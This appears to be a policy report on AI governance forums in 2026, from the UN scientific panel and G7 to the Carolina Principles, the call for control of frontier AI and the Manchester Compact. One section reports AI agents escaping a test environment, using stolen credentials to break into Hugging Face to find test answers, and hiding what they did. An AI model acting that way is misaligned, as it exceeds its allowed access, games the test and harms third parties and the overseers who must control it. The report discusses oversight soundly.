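The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries and a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the scientific report for the summits, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Ressa said the panel included only findings backed by broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

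In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned that the world has no assurance that people can prevent AI from causing harm, and that many countries cannot evaluate the most advanced systems for themselves. AI agents' capacity to do software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel also estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

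Like Bengio's team for the summits, the panel makes no policy recommendations, but it covers a much wider range of subjects, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. The UN sent the preliminary report to every member state, including the many that have never endorsed a summit declaration. Because Bengio leads both assessments, agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation.

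The UN is open to every government, but it has also copied the close access that companies have at the summits. In July the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include presidents, prime ministers and senior executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. It aims to widen access to AI and build trust, but has no power to regulate. Critics complained in an open letter that it had no members from civil society or universities, according to Stokel-Walker.

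### The G7

The G7's main contribution is the Hiroshima process, which Japan started during its 2023 presidency. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and companies can publish reports on how they follow it. Companies answer the same questions whichever country holds the presidency, so the process has more continuity than anything in the summit series except the scientific report and the institutes' network.

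The G7's Hiroshima process has continued, but leaders have not always paid attention to it. G7 countries updated its reporting framework in May 2026, around the time of a digital ministers' meeting whose declaration covers AI safety, adoption, digital resilience and children's safety online, according to the G7 (2026). When the leaders met at Évian in France the next month, their texts did not mention the process. Their published commitments on AI were largely about children, and included making chatbots adapt their language to the user's age and acting together against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The leaders also discussed sharing information on incidents and securing supply chains.

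Évian also made the G7 look more like an AI summit. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. It also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. Before the Paris summit, Velasco had argued that the close participation of companies set the AI summits apart. That is much less true now, though G7 leaders still have to divide their time between AI and other subjects, such as wars and trade.

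The G7 is also less united on AI than its reputation as a like-minded group suggests. Canada and Germany signed the September call for control of frontier models when it came out, but the United States, Japan, France, Italy and Britain did not.

### Chinese and American alternatives

China prefers forums in which it has more influence. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation and narrow the gap in AI capability.

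It is unclear how much the organisation will do. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among unnamed participants, some of whom saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. They also thought China had so far helped other countries less through diplomacy than by releasing open models, which a hospital, for example, can download for free whether or not its government joins the organisation.

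The United States has its own group, the supply-chain alliance Pax Silica. Ten members, including Germany and the EU, joined at a meeting in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Some participants in the same discussion feared that the Chinese and American groups would together encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between two camps. The AI summits and the G20 are useful partly because China and the United States both take part.

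### Military AI

REAIM, a separate series of summits on military AI, held its third meeting in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, several months late, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the meeting's 20 principles, ThePrint reports, and the United States and China did not. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, testing and training. Military and civil AI are hard to separate in practice because the same chips and models can serve both. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made this point when he warned the Global Dialogue about "killer robots", according to the UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

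### What brought severe risk back to leaders' attention

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They reached the internet and used stolen or compromised credentials to look for the test's answers on Hugging Face's systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not yet released. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests.

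The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face case. Bengio explained that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were now present in a real system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the immediate lesson as neglected cybersecurity. The graver worry was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

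The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that the systems would remain controllable. Although OpenAI's agents were stopped, a more capable agent might be better at avoiding detection.

Warnings from people in the industry added to the pressure. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10%. Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower AI development, according to The Straits Times. On 20 September senior American and Chinese officials promised further talks on AI safety, ahead of a planned meeting between their presidents. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September.

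By November the British government had further reason for concern. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said that conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies suggested AI development might soon involve little or no human work. Systems could then improve themselves in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Department for Work and Pensions had also suffered a cyberattack. The government was still investigating, but Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools.

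These events explain why leaders began discussing severe risk again. But G20 ministers, who met in early September after the Hugging Face breach, still produced a text about speeding up innovation.

### Three texts from late 2026

| | Carolina Principles | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 2 September | 21 September | Proposed on 30 November |
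| **Status** | Ministers have agreed, and leaders are due to adopt the text in December | Published, and open to more leaders | Britain hopes for agreement in 2027 |
| **Main aim** | Faster development and adoption of new technology | Human control of frontier AI | Human control of AI |
| **Approach to rules** | Use existing sector rules and add new ones only for gaps | Mandatory testing before deployment, and common standards | Independent checks, and openness about risks |
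| **International body** | None | Governments should explore one | None proposed so far |
| **Britain** | Backs it | Did not sign at launch | Proposed it |
| **United States** | Proposed it | Did not sign at launch | Has not endorsed it |
| **China** | Backs it | Did not sign at launch | Has not endorsed it |

#### The Carolina Principles

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and invited technology ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains 24 aims, which cover a technology's path from research through testing to wide use. For example, ministers aim to offer "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out a product under supervision while the government relaxes some rules. They also want governments to consider what is lost by adopting a technology late, as well as the harm it might do.

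The ministers prefer to regulate AI through each sector's existing rules, so a medical regulator would oversee medical AI and a financial regulator would oversee AI in banks. New rules should deal only with problems that existing law cannot adequately address. The published text of the principles contains no request to avoid creating new AI regulators, although Business Standard reports that it does. A government that found a gap in existing law could create a regulator to fill it and still follow the principles.

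The principles don't mention artificial intelligence by name. In a separate statement issued the same day, the ministers support "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" and wider use of AI in public services (G20, 2026). In both texts, they want countries to preserve national sovereignty in governing new technologies while taking part in international discussions. This is close to the position the United States took in New Delhi, where it rejected global governance, but in softer language that other governments could accept.

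Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said every G20 country had endorsed the principles. That would include Britain, China and Russia. The endorsement is a diplomatic achievement, but it commits them to little, because all 24 aims follow the words "We aim to" and each country can apply them flexibly. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, added a reservation, telling reporters that recent attacks by rogue AI models required governments to coordinate closely.

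Sam Altman and Elon Musk also attended and supported the administration's call for faster adoption and hands-off regulation. Less than two weeks later, they were among those calling for slower development. The two positions can be consistent, since a company can sell today's models widely while delaying the next ones. A government therefore needs to know whether an executive is talking about using AI or about building more powerful systems.

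#### The call for control

The September call came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) shows that 22 leaders signed it, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Some reports mistakenly give the number of countries as 22.

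The leaders suggested an international institution that would convene governments when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They did not ask for a pause in AI development.

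Stubb would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, according to Infocom, a Greek technology site that summarised an interview in Politico. But he left the form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN. The call creates no agency and defines no thresholds, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Governments would have to negotiate both. Guterres nevertheless welcomed the call and warned of a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

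The call had Nordic origins, but its signatories came from several regions. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates joined 11 European countries, Australia and Canada. South Africa and Türkiye are missing from the New Delhi declaration, but their absence there did not mean they had lost interest in international work on AI. The list on the President of the Republic of Finland's website includes the Emirates, which is due to host the 2028 AI summit, but not Switzerland or India.

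#### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" to that effect. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four safeguards:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
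- **Openness:** developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham offered other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Florida. He did not propose a new international body. As of early December 2026, the compact has no agreed text and no other government has publicly signed up to it.

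Three of the four safeguards closely resemble the September call, so Britain probably did not stay out because it disagreed with the call's main aims. The British government may have objected to the proposed institution or wanted to keep the subject for its own presidency. Both explanations fit the record, but there is no direct evidence for either.

### A fourth text from Paris

The Paris Call, the declaration that leaders and companies signed on 9 November, is stricter in places than any of these three. The Dutch government counted nine leaders and nine companies as signatories, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The nine leaders may include some who only took part in the talks.

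Burnham was one of them. The others included the leaders of Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). None of their countries is on the Canadian list. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Burnham promised at the meeting to give AI a leading place in Britain's G20 year, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

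The signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, and the governments among them plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report dangers. The Élysée's official version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in Canada's official version does not. Verification means checking that others keep their promises, and it is usually the hardest part of an arms control agreement to negotiate.

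### Do so many forums help or hurt?

A common worry is that governments will choose the least demanding text. The numbers seem to support this, since fewer governments signed as the demands became more specific. All G20 members reportedly backed the Carolina Principles, 20 countries and the European Commission backed the September call, and six countries are on the Canadian list for the Paris Call.

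But that does not show that any government turned down a stronger text because a weaker one was available. If Lutnick was right about unanimity, Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye and the EU backed both the Carolina Principles and the call for control within three weeks. The United States would probably have refused the call anyway, since it had rejected global governance of AI in February. France did not sign in September, but it organised a more detailed text in November.

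Britain is probably the best example of a government that can look active in every forum without accepting any specific duty. It has backed the Carolina Principles, but it stayed out of the September call and is missing from the Canadian list for the Paris Call. It is also asking others to agree to a compact that does not yet exist. The compact will show whether Britain is avoiding commitments or preparing better ones.

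There is more evidence for the opposite view, that having several forums allows work to continue when one is blocked. Severe risks almost disappeared from the declarations in Paris and New Delhi, but governments soon took them up elsewhere. The signatories of the September call launched it alongside a General Assembly of 193 states, but needed only their own consent. Støre told Politico that the G7 and the G20 could be more focused forums than the UN, and asked Britain's G20 presidency to get involved. Ten weeks later Burnham proposed the compact.

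Later forums also built on the work of earlier ones. The Paris Call names the efforts it builds on, including the Hiroshima process, the promises companies made in Seoul, the Évian meeting, the Security Council's discussion and the September call. Its signatories want to use the existing network of AI safety institutes to make test results easier to compare. A promise made at an AI summit can therefore remain useful after later hosts lose interest in it.

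Working outside a blocked forum is less effective when the government blocking it controls the technology. Neither the United States nor China signed the September call at its launch or appears on the Canadian list for the Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, so other governments can deal with American companies directly. But the list does not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The US government can also interrupt such cooperation, as it did when it asked companies not to share new models with the British institute.

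Having many forums is also a burden, mostly for small governments. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, officials could have attended the G7, Pax Silica, the Global Dialogue, AI for Good, another UN digital forum and the Shanghai conference. A large foreign ministry can send a specialist to each, but a government with two or three people working on AI has to choose, and may endorse texts that its experts had no time to influence. One participant quoted by Tanner and colleagues suggested that the UN should act like the conductor of an orchestra and coordinate the existing bodies instead of creating more rules. That would help most if it included a shared calendar and a clear division of subjects.

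The G20 leaders are scheduled to meet in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December 2026 and are due to formally adopt the Carolina Principles there. Burnham would then endorse light regulation two weeks after calling for a line in the sand. The two positions are compatible in theory, because the principles allow new rules for problems that existing law does not cover, and an AI system that escapes human control is clearly such a problem. It will be harder to persuade the United States and China to accept outside checks on their developers. If either country refuses, Britain will have to weaken the compact until every G20 member can accept it, or take a stronger version to a smaller group.
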